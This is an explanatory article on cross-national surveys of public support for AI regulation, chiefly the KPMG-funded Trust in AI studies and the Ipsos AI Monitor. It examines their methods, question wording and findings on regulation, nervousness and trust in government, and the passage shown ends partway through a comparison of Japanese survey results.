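# Cross-national surveys of support for AI regulation: the KPMG–university Trust in AI studies and the Ipsos AI Monitor

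## The two survey series and how they ask their questions

Cross-national surveys of support for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) ask people in many countries the same questions, so that readers can compare countries such as Finland and India. Two series supply most of the figures in circulation. University researchers in Australia run the Trust in AI studies with funding from KPMG, an international accounting and consulting network. The market research company Ipsos runs the Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly online survey. The public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compendium of AI data, draws on both.

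The Trust in AI studies ask whether AI needs regulation, whether existing laws and safeguards are enough, and who should do the regulating. The Ipsos AI Monitor asks whether AI makes people nervous and whether they trust their own government to regulate it. Someone can want strict rules but distrust the government that would write them, so a high figure on one measure does not imply a high figure on the others.

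### The Trust in AI studies

Nicole Gillespie, a management professor who specialises in trust, and her colleague Steve Lockey lead the Trust in AI studies. The programme began with a survey of Australians in 2020. The team then surveyed more than 6,000 people in Australia, the United States, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to the University of Queensland's *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

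In late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the team surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, chosen because they led their regions in AI activity and readiness. The results came out in 2023 as the University of Queensland's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. That study also measured change "since 2020" in the five countries surveyed earlier, although the earlier results are dated 2021, probably because the interviews took place in 2020 and the results were published the next year. The same gap between fieldwork and publication recurs in the series, which is why some writers date the 17-country survey to 2022 and others to 2023.

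The latest wave is much larger, covering 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*). It also includes a larger share of emerging economies, as classified by the International Monetary Fund: 17 of the 47 countries, compared with four of the 17 in 2022 (Brazil, China, India and South Africa). The team therefore measures trends only in the 17 countries surveyed in both waves. It drew a new sample each time, so the trends show changes in populations, not in the same individuals. In June 2026 the team's project page still presented the 2025 study and showed no sign of a fifth wave.

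Citations of the series name two universities because the team moved. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2023), KPMG's own edition of the 17-country findings, lists Gillespie as KPMG Chair in Organizational Trust at the University of Queensland. Knowles (2025) reported in *Global study reveals public trust is lagging growing AI adoption* that by April 2025 Gillespie was Chair of Trust at Melbourne Business School, part of the University of Melbourne, and Lockey was a research fellow there. The 2025 report therefore appeared under Melbourne's name, although its ethics approval came from Queensland, as Gillespie and colleagues note in the university's research repository.

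KPMG paid for part of both global studies. The 2023 study used a KPMG grant attached to Gillespie's chair and an Australian Government grant to an AI research group at Queensland. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the 2025 study. University researchers led the design, data collection, analysis and reporting of both studies, while KPMG staff advised. In 2023, Ali Akbari was both a KPMG adviser and a named author of the report. The 2025 report has five authors, all from the Melbourne research team, but four of the five KPMG advisers from 2023 sat on its advisory group.

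### From questionnaire to percentage

The 2024–25 wave has the most detailed account of its method. Dynata, which supplies online panels (pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys), provided between 1,001 and 1,098 respondents in each country. In most countries, Gillespie and colleagues matched the sample to official statistics on gender, age and region to within 5 percent. The most common shortfall was too few people over 65. The researchers don't report how they matched the samples, but survey companies usually set quotas, which close a survey to a group once enough of its members have answered.

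The team wrote the questionnaire in English and piloted it on two samples, of 751 and 793 people. A professional then translated it into each country's main language or languages, and a different translator put that version back into English. Back-translation exposes questions whose meaning has shifted. Respondents could also take the survey in English.

People first answered questions about themselves and about their understanding of AI. They then read a definition of AI, adapted from that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and some everyday examples, such as spotting credit card fraud. After that the survey assigned each person at random to one of four versions:

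- AI systems in general;
- generative AI, which creates text, images and other content from a user's prompts;
- healthcare AI, which doctors use to inform diagnosis and treatment;
- human resources AI, which managers use to inform hiring and promotion.

Respondents read a short description of their assigned system and then answered the questions on trust, emotions and regulation with that system in mind. The statement about regulation, for instance, was worded to match the system: "Regulation of AI [specific application] is needed". A national figure for the need for regulation therefore combines answers to four slightly different questions, each put to about 250 people. The choice of system can affect the answers: 52% of those who read about healthcare AI were willing to trust it, compared with 42% of those who read about human resources AI.

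The versions also changed between waves. In 2022 they covered AI in general, healthcare, human resources, public safety and security, and systems that recommend products to consumers. The 2024 wave added a version on generative AI. Gillespie and colleagues compare the two years using only the three versions common to both, so the 2024 figure in their trend comparisons can differ from their headline figure for 2024.

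Finally, the team removed careless answers by dropping people who finished implausibly fast or failed the attention checks, which came at two points in the survey. It also dropped people who failed only one check if they showed other signs of inattention, such as giving the same response to item after item or writing nonsense in the open questions.

Most of the questions on regulation offer seven answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with a neutral point in the middle. The published share who "agree" combines "somewhat agree", "agree" and "strongly agree", so the published country figures on the need for regulation do not separate people who lean mildly toward it from people who are firmly convinced.

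Gillespie and colleagues report that 71% agreed on this question in both 2022 and 2024, with mean scores of 2.5 and 2.6. Those means cannot be on a scale from 1 to 7, because if 71% of people score 5 or higher, the mean is at least 3.8 even when everyone else scores 1. They fit a three-point coding, with 1 for disagreement, 2 for unsure and 3 for agreement. On that coding, the full 47-country result (70% agree, 13% unsure, 17% disagree) gives a mean of 2.5. The percentages are unaffected, but these means should not be compared with the study's other averages.

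Four statements measure perceived adequacy, the belief that current laws and safeguards are enough to make AI use safe. The statements are that there is adequate regulation of AI, that current law helps to make its use safe, that governance processes protect against problems, and that there are enough safeguards to make the respondent feel comfortable. Respondents need no legal knowledge to answer. The published percentage combines the answers to all four statements, so it reflects both how people judge the law and how comfortable they feel.

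The survey asks who should regulate AI by having respondents judge each of five arrangements separately: international law, the national government and existing regulators, a dedicated AI regulator, the industry itself, and co-regulation by industry and government. Because respondents can endorse more than one, the shares add up to far more than 100%, and a high figure for one arrangement does not mean that people prefer it to the others.

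The survey asks people to what extent they feel worried and offers five answers. Gillespie and colleagues count everyone who picks "moderately", "very" or "extremely" as worried. This includes the middle answer, "moderately", whereas the middle answer on the agreement questions counts as neutral. A worry figure of 60% therefore doesn't indicate the same strength of feeling as an agreement figure of 60%.

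### The Ipsos AI Monitor

Ipsos has run its AI Monitor every year from 2022 to 2026. For the latest wave, it surveyed 23,532 people in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026, with about 1,000 people in some countries and about 500 in others. If these samples were random, a national result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 people and about 4 with 500. The survey uses online panels, which are not random samples, so the real uncertainty is larger.

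A yearly survey can date a change more closely than one with a two-year gap. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that the one sudden shift in opinion came between the company's 2022 and 2023 waves, when ChatGPT appeared, with little change since. The Trust in AI studies surveyed people just before ChatGPT appeared and not again until two years later, so they cannot show when any shift occurred within that interval.

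Ipsos asks people how far they agree with short statements, such as that products and services using AI make them nervous. Its headline figures also combine stronger and weaker agreement. For example, in Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), 79% agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI, but only 40%, about half of those who agreed, did so strongly.

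The international figure that Ipsos publishes is a country average, in which each country's result counts about equally, whatever its population. The overall figures in the Trust in AI studies are effectively country averages too, because every country contributes roughly 1,000 people. Averaging the 47 national percentages of people who say AI regulation is needed gives 70.1%, which matches the published overall figure of 70%. Estonia, with fewer than 1.5 million inhabitants, therefore counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Neither series estimates the opinion of the world's population, so phrases such as "70% of people worldwide" misdescribe the results.

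Such an average also depends on which countries are surveyed. The 2025 Trust in AI study covers 28 of the 32 countries in the 2026 AI Monitor and 19 others. Its only Southeast Asian country is Singapore, so it covers little of a region whose people Stanford HAI finds consistently among the most optimistic about AI. Comparing the shared countries one by one is therefore better than comparing the two series' overall figures.

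Ipsos also runs a separate AI survey for Google, covering 21 countries, and released the third yearly edition in January 2026 (Ipsos, 2026). Reports sometimes call either this survey or the AI Monitor "the Ipsos survey", but their figures are not interchangeable. Gillespie and colleagues cite an edition of the Google survey in support of their findings.

The two series' questions about confidence in government are also worded similarly but measure different things. The 2022 wave of the Trust in AI studies asked about confidence in governments to "develop, use and govern" AI, while the 2024–25 wave asked only about developing and using it in the public's interest. Using AI in government hospitals and tax offices is different from regulating private companies, so only the Ipsos question isolates trust in government as a regulator.

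| Measure | Who counts toward the published share | Series |
|---|---|---|
| Need for regulation | People who agree that regulation of AI is needed | Trust in AI studies |
| Perceived adequacy | People who agree that current laws and safeguards are enough (four statements combined) | Trust in AI studies |
| Who should regulate | People who agree with each of five arrangements, rated separately | Trust in AI studies |
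| Nervousness | People who agree that products and services using AI make them nervous | Ipsos AI Monitor; the Trust in AI studies ask about worry instead |
| Trust in government to regulate | People who agree that they trust their government to regulate AI | Ipsos AI Monitor |

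## Whether people want AI regulated, and by whom

In the 2024–25 wave of the Trust in AI studies, 70% of respondents agreed that regulation of AI is needed and 17% disagreed. Gillespie and colleagues call this a strong public mandate for regulation. But it is hard to tell what kind of regulation respondents want, because the survey statement doesn't specify a rule, a regulator or a degree of strictness. Both someone who wants the government to license AI developers and someone who thinks existing privacy law is enough could agree with it.

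### Needed, adequate or excessive

Agreement that AI regulation is needed varies little across most of the 47 countries, falling between 63% and 77% in 35 of them. Finland is highest at 86%. India is lowest at 48% and is the only country where fewer than half agree. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is second lowest at 57%.

Countries differ far more on whether existing regulation is adequate. Agreement is 43% overall and ranges from 23% in New Zealand, Finland and Japan to 73% in India. Each percentage combines answers to four statements, so a person who thinks the law helps but still feels uneasy about AI counts toward both the "agree" and "disagree" totals.

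Across the 47 countries, 43% of people agreed that current AI rules are sufficient, 38% disagreed and 19% gave neutral answers. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that the rules fall short of public expectations because the last two groups together make up 57%. More people agreed than disagreed in 28 of the countries. More than half disagreed in just eight: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and the United States.

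In advanced economies, 37% rate the safeguards adequate, compared with 55% in emerging economies. Much of that gap comes from India, Nigeria, China, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt, where the figure is between 67% and 73%. The other 11 emerging economies average 47%.

For lawmakers, the important group is people who want regulation and don't think they have enough of it. The published percentages give only a range for its size. If the merged adequacy figure is treated as a single statement, the group makes up at least 27% of respondents (the 70% who see a need, minus the 43% who are satisfied) and at most 57% (everyone who is not satisfied). The range is 63% to 77% in Finland and 0% to 27% in India.

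People can consistently believe both that AI needs regulation and that existing regulation is adequate. In the UAE, 57% say regulation is needed and 68% say it is adequate, so at least a quarter must believe both.

People could rate the rules as inadequate because they find them too heavy, and a separate question asked whether there is too much regulation of AI. In advanced economies 20% agreed, 45% disagreed and 35% were neutral or didn't know, so most of the dissatisfaction there is probably with rules that people see as too weak or missing. Emerging economies split more evenly, with 38% agreeing, 32% disagreeing and 30% neutral or answering that they didn't know. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were the only countries where a majority said there was too much regulation. All four are among the six countries most satisfied with their safeguards. People there may believe the rules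 are more than enough, but a habit of agreeing with survey statements would produce the same pattern.

### Rating laws that people have not heard of

Most respondents (83%) were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy that applies to AI in their country. Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. Norway had the highest awareness among advanced economies, at 32%.

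This makes the adequacy ratings hard to interpret. 43% of respondents thought the safeguards adequate but only 17% knew of a law or policy, so at least 26% thought the safeguards adequate without knowing of any law or policy behind them.

That can be reasonable, just as it is reasonable to trust supermarket food without being able to name a food safety law. But such a rating mainly reflects confidence that someone is dealing with the matter, and perhaps comfort with AI itself, so it is weak evidence of whether a country's rules are any good. Dissatisfaction is weak evidence too, since some people who call the safeguards inadequate may not know which ones they have. Gillespie and colleagues accept that low awareness may partly explain the poor ratings, and they advise governments to publicise the laws that already apply as well as to write new ones.

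The ratings also correspond poorly to each country's AI laws at the time. According to Gillespie and colleagues, China and Singapore had unusually broad AI rules, while India was still debating a framework and Saudi Arabia and the UAE had guidelines or proposals but no comprehensive legislation. Yet 73% of Indians and 68% of Saudis and Emiratis rated the safeguards adequate, compared with 52% of Singaporeans.

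The European Union offers a more direct comparison, because its AI Act, a comprehensive law on AI, applies in all member states. Gillespie and colleagues found no difference between people in countries under the Act and people in other advanced economies in how adequate they thought AI regulation was or how aware they were of it. They attribute this to timing. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its first obligations did not apply until 2 February 2025, about two weeks after the survey closed. The result is therefore better used as a baseline for a later survey than as evidence that the Act failed to reassure Europeans.

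Ratings still differed widely within the EU, from 23% in Finland to 52% in Latvia. Both countries are subject to the Act, so something else must explain the gap, such as national law or confidence in institutions.

### Little change on average since 2022

In the 17 countries that the team surveyed twice, the share of people who thought AI needs regulation stayed at 71%. That is surprising because, between the two surveys, ChatGPT appeared, AI use at work grew quickly, worry rose, and the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks fell from 50% to 41%.

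One explanation is that most people had made up their minds before they used a chatbot. Another is that the measure counts mild and strong agreement alike, so support could have grown stronger without the percentage rising.

Perceived adequacy was flat on average too, at 4.0 on the seven-point scale in both waves, but here countries moved in opposite directions. South Korea rose from 3.4 to 4.0, the largest change in either direction. Germany fell from 4.1 to 3.7 and Canada from 3.7 to 3.3. Gillespie and colleagues report a trend towards lower ratings in nine of the 17 countries, with the biggest drop in Germany, where the share rating the rules adequate went from 41% to 31%. (Germany's headline figure for 2024–25, which includes answers about generative AI, is 33%.)

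Australia has the longest record. Members of the research team reported in an article for the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) that 35% of Australians thought the safeguards were sufficient in 2022, a share that had not changed substantively since 2020. Between 2022 and 2024–25, Australia's average score on the questions asked in both surveys fell from 3.7 to 3.4.

### Whether adequate regulation builds trust

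Gillespie and colleagues found that people who think the safeguards are adequate are much more likely to trust AI and accept its use, which gives policymakers a practical reason to care about these ratings. The correlation with perceived adequacy is .67 for trust, .64 for acceptance and .45 for use of AI, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

To compare this with other influences, the team used structural equation modelling, which estimates several relationships at once. The model includes four possible sources of trust, each with a standardised coefficient. The coefficient is the difference in trust, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in that source when the others are held constant.

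| Possible source of trust | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Institutional: adequate safeguards, and confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI | .62 |
| Expected benefits of AI | .23 |
| AI literacy, including training | .11 |
| Concern about risks | −.08 |

Together the predictors account for 79% of the variation in trust. Trust in turn predicts acceptance of AI, with a coefficient of .43. The institutional factor is linked to acceptance mostly through trust (.62 × .43, or about .27), with a smaller direct link of .17.

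The .62 coefficient is for a factor that combines the belief that laws are adequate with confidence in governments, technology companies, other businesses, universities and hospitals to develop and use AI in the public interest. The model gives no separate coefficient for the belief about laws, so the .62 does not measure the effect of regulation.

The model also cannot show the direction of influence, because each person answered all the questions in one sitting. Adequate safeguards may lead people to trust AI, but people who already trust AI may assume that somebody has made it safe, and generally trusting people may score high on both measures. The two measures will also correlate whatever the causes, because their questions overlap. Perceived adequacy includes whether there are enough safeguards for the respondent to feel comfortable with AI, and the trust measure includes whether AI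 is safe and secure to use.

Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that causality "cannot and should not be inferred" from the data, but in the main text they call the four factors "drivers" and describe the factors' "influence" on trust. They point out that the model resembles the one in their 2023 report. This similarity makes the association more secure, but neither one-off survey can establish its direction.

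The country scores in the 2025 report allow a rough test of whether better safeguards raise trust. Average trust and average perceived adequacy of safeguards correlate at about .91 across the 47 countries, with Nigeria, India and China high on both and Finland low on both. If better safeguards do raise trust, it should also have held up better in countries where perceived adequacy rose between 2022 and 2024–25. There is little evidence that it did. In South Korea, perceived adequacy rose by 0.6 points while willingness to rely on AI stayed at 4.1. In Japan, perceived adequacy rose from 3.3 to 3.5 while willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.0 to 3.3. Across the 17 countries, the two changes correlate at only about .3, which could easily be chance with so few cases. Two years may be too short for an effect to appear, so these results don't rule one out, but they give little support for a strong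 one.

In the 2024–25 wave, 84% of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws, regulations or policies governed its responsible use. But the survey listed eight such assurances, including a right to opt out of data use and human power to override the system, and seven of them scored between 82% and 86%. Respondents seem to have welcomed nearly any reassurance. They were also predicting their own reactions, which people often do badly.

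### Who should regulate

A majority of respondents supported each of the five arrangements that the survey asked about.

| AI should be regulated by | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| Industry, government and existing regulators together (co-regulation) | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| The government, existing regulators or both | 69% | 17% | 14% |
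| Industry that uses or develops AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | 21% | 15% |

The shares add up to 345%, so the average respondent endorsed about three and a half of the five arrangements. Melbourne Business School reports that majorities in almost all countries endorse all five. These answers show which arrangements people would tolerate but don't identify the one they would choose.

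International law and regulation is the most popular option in most countries, and support ranges from 60% to 86% across countries. Gillespie and colleagues suggest this may be because people recognise that AI companies operate across borders, beyond the reach of any single government. That is plausible, but the option is also the vaguest of the five, since it names no institution that could disappoint people and no power that their country would have to give up. Some governments have been less keen. Shortly after the survey, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit, which 58 countries endorsed.

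Gillespie and colleagues also report that people in most countries prefer regulation by national government or co-regulation to industry self-regulation or an independent regulator. Overall, the differences are only four to seven percentage points. Industry regulation draws the most opposition, at 18%. The independent regulator has the lowest agreement because more people are neutral about it, perhaps because few countries have such a body and respondents find it hard to picture.

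An independent regulator did better in Australia in 2022 than in the later 47-country figures, where it ranked last. ANZSOG reports that 72% of Australians supported one, the same share as supported regulation by government and existing regulators. This suggests that the option may not rank last everywhere, but a result from one country in an earlier wave does not show that support has since fallen.

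### Specific rules are more popular than regulation in general

Support rises when a question names a particular harm. In the 2024–25 wave, 70% agreed that regulation of AI is needed, while 88% agreed that there should be laws to prevent the spread of AI-generated misinformation. At least 18% of respondents therefore backed such laws without agreeing that AI needs regulation.

The survey's design may be part of the explanation. The general question referred to whichever system a respondent had read about, so someone could see no need to regulate a hospital's diagnostic software and still want a law against fake news videos. The misinformation statement also mentions the harm but not the drawbacks of regulating it. It leaves out who would decide what counts as misinformation and what should happen to people who spread it.

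Gillespie and colleagues and Melbourne Business School both report that 87% of people want laws on AI-generated misinformation and action by media companies. This figure appears to average the 88% who supported laws, the 86% who supported stricter fact-checking by news and social media companies, and the 86% who supported these companies making sure people can tell when content comes from AI.

That last demand is close to one in the Ipsos AI Monitor. In the 2026 wave, an average of 80% across 32 countries agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI. India, which ranks last in the Trust in AI studies on the need for regulation, was slightly above average at 83%. The figure was 91% in Indonesia, which the Trust in AI studies do not cover.

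The two surveys had different respondents, so the figures can't show that the same Indians hold both views. But they are evidence against reading India's 48% as hostility to all regulation. Requiring companies to disclose AI use doesn't restrict users, so people who are enthusiastic about AI have little reason to oppose it.

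## Nervousness about AI and trust in governments to regulate it

The Ipsos AI Monitor has measured nervousness about AI since its first wave, and in 2025 it added a question about trust in government. The results only weakly support the ideas that fear of AI leads people to want it regulated and that distrust of the government leads them to fear it.

### Nervous and excited at once

Ipsos asks about nervousness and excitement in two separate statements, so a person can agree with both, one or neither. In the 2026 wave, the country averages were 50% nervous and 51% excited. Because the two groups can overlap, these figures don't show that the public is evenly split.

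| Country, 2026 | Nervous | Excited |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 67% | 26% |
| India | 63% | 79% |
| Great Britain | 62% | 29% |
| Japan | 31% | 47% |

In India the two figures add up to 142%, so at least 42% of respondents agreed with both statements. In Japan they add up to 78%, so at least 22% agreed with neither. Ipsos reports that many people feel both emotions. The averages of 50% and 51% are not enough to show this, because they guarantee an overlap of only one percentage point.

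*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a 25-country survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation. Pew captured mixed feelings directly by asking whether people were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In many countries the largest group answered "equally", and in no country were more than three in ten mainly excited. In Ipsos' 2025 wave, by contrast, more than half of respondents were excited in 13 of 30 countries. Much of that difference probably comes from the question, since Ipsos respondents can report excitement without weighing it against concern.

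Nervousness also varied less across demographic groups than excitement did. In Ipsos' *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023), nervousness was between 51% and 54% in every group by sex, generation, income, education and employment. Excitement ranged from 38% among baby boomers to 64% among Generation Z, the youngest adults.

### The English-speaking countries

People in mainly English-speaking countries stand out for being nervous about AI without being excited. In the 2025 wave, 61% to 67% of respondents in each of Australia, Canada, Ireland, Great Britain and the United States were nervous, while 31% to 41% were excited. Ipsos (2025) calls this group the Anglosphere and contrasts it with continental Europe, where people tend to be less nervous but only moderately excited, and with Southeast Asia, where excitement is high. Ipsos found that the median age of a country's population did not explain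 most of these differences.

The English-speaking countries stood out less before ChatGPT. In late 2021, between 49% and 52% of respondents in Australia, Canada, Great Britain and the United States were nervous about AI, much the same as in India, South Africa and Saudi Arabia. By mid-2023, the six most nervous countries were these four, Ireland and New Zealand.

In Great Britain, excitement about AI fell by eight percentage points between 2025 and 2026, to 29%, while nervousness barely changed, from 61% to 62%. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) suggests that AI may not be living up to the hype, and notes that the share of Britons who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. Disappointment would explain why excitement fell without a similar rise in nervousness, but Ipsos did not test that explanation.

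### One jump, then little change

Nearly all the rise in nervousness came between the first two waves.

| Ipsos wave | Countries | Nervous | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 28 | 39% | Not asked |
| 2023 | 31 | 52% | 54% |
| 2024 | 32 | 50% | 53% |
| 2025 | 30 | 53% | 52% |
| 2026 | 32 | 50% | 51% |

(For 2025, Stanford HAI (2026) gives 52% nervous where Ipsos gives 53%.)

Nervousness rose in all 25 countries that took part in both of the first two waves, by about 11 points on average, so changes in the list of countries do not account for the jump. The increase was largest in Italy, from 26% to 50%, and in France, from 32% to 52%. In South Africa, nervousness rose by one point.

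Ipsos (2024) links the rise to ChatGPT, which is plausible but uncertain because Ipsos has no survey data from the months just before the launch. It conducted the interviews for *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November and December 2021 and began the next round in late May 2023. ChatGPT appeared about two-thirds of the way through that gap.

While nervousness rose over those 18 months, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks also rose slightly, by about three points. Ipsos did not ask about excitement in the first wave, so we don't know whether it rose too.

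Since 2023, the average share of people who are nervous about AI has stayed between 50% and 53%, but the share has varied more within individual countries. In India, it went from 58% in 2023 to 51% in 2024 and 65% in 2025. A one-year change in a single country is therefore poor evidence of a trend.

The Trust in AI studies include a survey from just before ChatGPT's release, which the Ipsos series lacks. Gillespie and colleagues found that worry rose from 49% to 62% across 17 countries between 2022 and 2024. Both series show a rise of 13 points, but the match is partly coincidence because they use different questions, countries and dates. The two periods overlap from late 2022 to mid-2023, the first months after ChatGPT's release. If worry followed the same path as nervousness, most of its rise came in those months rather than gradually over the two years.

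Other measures in the Trust in AI studies moved the same way. Concern about specific risks, such as cyberattacks and job losses, increased in nine of the 17 countries and fell in none. The share of people at least moderately concerned rose from 67% to 85% in the Netherlands and from 65% to 79% in Germany. The belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks declined in 15 countries, most steeply in Brazil (from 71% to 44%) and India (from 72% to 55%).

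### Whether worry drives the demand for regulation

In the same 17 countries over the same two years, worry rose 13 points, but the share of people who said AI regulation is needed stayed at 71%. If worry makes people want regulation, that share should have risen too.

But rising worry might have increased support for regulation only slightly. If worried people were 20 percentage points more likely than others to say that AI needs regulation, and another 13% of the population became worried, the total would rise by only 2.6 points (13% of 20). Other changes could easily have offset that. For example, people with AI training are less likely to see a need for regulation, and experience with AI spread quickly in this period, with the share of employees who used it at work rising from 54% to 67%. The flat trend is therefore evidence against a strong effect of worry but is compatible with a modest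 one.

Gillespie and colleagues found that concern about negative outcomes was consistent across age, income and education groups, and about equal in advanced and emerging economies (79% and 78%). Demand for regulation, however, varied by income and age. Only 54% of people with high incomes said AI needed regulation, compared with 72% to 75% of those with middle and low incomes. The figure was 79% among people aged 55 and over and 61% in the youngest age group. Since these groups were about equally concerned, concern cannot explain why they disagree about regulation.

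People with high and low incomes differ much more in their views of existing rules and in what they expect to gain from AI. Among those with high incomes, 69% regarded current regulation as sufficient and 90% expected benefits from AI, compared with 28% and 74% of those with low incomes. People who benefit from AI and believe the rules are working have less reason to ask for regulation, even if they take the risks seriously.

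Nervousness about AI and support for regulating it can also differ at the country level. In Ipsos' 2025 wave, India was the second most nervous of the 30 countries, at 65%, but ranked last on the need for regulation.

Worry and demand for regulation may still be linked among individuals. A direct test would compare worried and unworried respondents in the same country who have similar incomes and similar views of existing law. Concern about listed risks is also a different measure from feeling worried, because people can acknowledge a risk calmly.

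### Trust in one's own government

In the 2025 wave, Ipsos asked people whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. On average, 54% agreed, 37% disagreed and 9% gave no opinion. Trust was highest in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%), all in Southeast Asia. It was lowest in the United States (31%), Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%). In Japan, 17% gave no opinion, the most in any country, whereas in the United States 58% disagreed.

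Ipsos added the question to test a theory about why people are more nervous in some countries than in others. It is unclear whether Ipsos repeated the question in 2026, because neither its summary of that year's survey nor its article on Britain, which discusses Britons' lack of trust at some length, gives a result for it. The 2025 figures alone cannot show a trend.

The company's 2025 report suggests that Americans' low trust "could certainly account for some of the high levels of nervousness" in the United States. The report also plots each country's trust against its nervousness, and across the 30 countries there is almost no correlation between the two (about .04). If distrust made populations nervous, countries with lower trust would tend to be more nervous.

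Nervousness about AI was only very weakly related to trust in government to regulate it. Americans and Japanese had almost the same low trust in their governments, but 64% of Americans were nervous, compared with 29% of Japanese. Irish respondents were as nervous as Americans, also at 64%, although 49% of them trusted their government. Singaporeans, the most trusting of all, were slightly more nervous than Hungarians. Japan is an unusual case, but excluding it only changes the correlation to about −.15, which is still very weak.

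Trust in government and nervousness about AI could be linked among individuals even if the two are uncorrelated across countries. In both Japan and the United States, people who distrust the government might be more nervous than those who trust it. But if the Japanese were calmer overall for unrelated reasons, national averages could obscure the link. A national habit of agreeing with survey statements could also obscure it by raising both reported trust and reported nervousness in the same countries. Only individual responses could show whether the link exists, and even those could not show whether distrust causes nervousness or the reverse.

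Trust in government does correlate with excitement, at about .71 across the same countries, and Ipsos notes that many of the most excited countries also have high trust. Ipsos attributes the excitement to people expecting AI to help the economy. Singapore also ranks first on that measure, with 57% expecting AI to improve the national economy, compared with 28% in the United States. Confidence in the country's direction could produce both the trust and the excitement, even if AI regulation had no effect on either.

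The 2025 Trust in AI study has no equivalent question, since it measures confidence in governments only to develop and use AI. Gillespie and colleagues report a correlation of .51 between perceived adequacy of regulation and confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI, including governments. This correlation is substantial, but each measure accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other, so confidence in those who use AI is a poor substitute for an opinion of those who regulate it.

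### Pew's comparison of four regulators

In its 2025 survey, Pew asked people about foreign regulators as well as their own, which neither series does. Each result is a median, the figure for the middle country when all 25 are ranked.

| Trust to regulate AI effectively | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

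Pew Research Center's median of 55% for trust in one's own country to regulate AI is almost the same as Ipsos' average of 54%, but the two surveys differ much more in individual countries. In Pew's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, about two-thirds or more of people in Germany, the Netherlands and Australia trusted their country, compared with 49%, 48% and 46% in the Ipsos survey from the same year. In India, the figure was 89% in Pew's survey and 65% in Ipsos'.

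The wording may explain part of the difference. Pew asked about "your country" while Ipsos asked about the government, and people who dislike the party in power may still trust their country's courts and civil servants. Pew also asked about regulating effectively, which concerns competence, while Ipsos's word "responsibly" invites a judgement about motives. Neither figure is the correct level of trust, so each should be quoted with the question that was asked.

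People can have a lot of trust in their country to regulate AI without knowing much about AI policy. In Pew's survey, 71% of Indians had that much trust, but only 14% had heard a lot about AI. Most of those with a lot of trust must have been expressing a general faith in their country. At the other extreme, only 22% of Greeks trusted their country to regulate AI.

People trusted the European Union to regulate AI nearly as much as they trusted their own countries. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that a median of 54% trusted the EU in the nine member states surveyed and 48% in the other countries, so it has some credibility as an AI regulator among people its laws do not govern. People trusted the US and China, home to most leading AI developers, much less.

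In the Trust in AI study, 76% of respondents endorsed international regulation. But any workable international agreement on AI would need the consent of the United States and China, and in the typical country more people distrust than trust each country to regulate AI.

### Wanting regulation and distrusting the regulator

In every country except India, at least 57% of respondents said AI needs regulation, and 58% of Americans did not trust their government to regulate it. If both samples represent the same public, at least 15% of Americans, and probably many more, want AI regulated but do not trust their government to do it.

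People can want AI regulated even if they doubt their government will do it well. They may also trust companies less than the government. In Canada, only 40% trusted the government to regulate AI responsibly, but 30% trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data. Hungary is the striking exception, with 33% trusting the government and 55% the companies. Hungarians who want regulation might well prefer it to come from the EU or an independent body.

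People can also distrust the government to regulate AI for opposing reasons. One person expects it to give in to technology companies and pass weak rules, another expects it to stifle a useful industry, and a third fears that it will use AI rules to control what people say online. All three would disagree with the Ipsos statement, but the first probably wants stricter law, the second wants less regulation, and the third may want law that restrains the government itself. Legislators can therefore learn little from a low trust score about how strict to be.

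High trust may even reduce the demand for regulation. Most Indians trust their government to regulate AI, and most rate the existing safeguards as adequate. People who believe that the authorities are already handling AI well may hear the statement that regulation "is needed" as a complaint they do not share.

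## How far the figures can be compared

A survey figure depends on how the question is worded, who answers it and how readily they agree with statements. When two surveys or countries differ on any of these, a gap between their figures may not reflect a difference of opinion.

### Worried or nervous: the case of Japan

In the 2025 Trust in AI study, 70% of Japanese respondents felt worried about AI. In the Ipsos AI Monitor a few months later, only 29% of Japanese respondents said AI products and services made them nervous.

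Part of this gap probably arises because "worried" includes people who chose "moderately", the middle answer. The published figure does not separate them from the "very" and "extremely" worried. Japan's average worry score of 3.1 out of 5 would fit several splits, including 40% very worried, 30% moderately worried and 30% slightly worried. With that split, counting only the "very" and "extremely" worried would remove about three-quarters of the gap.

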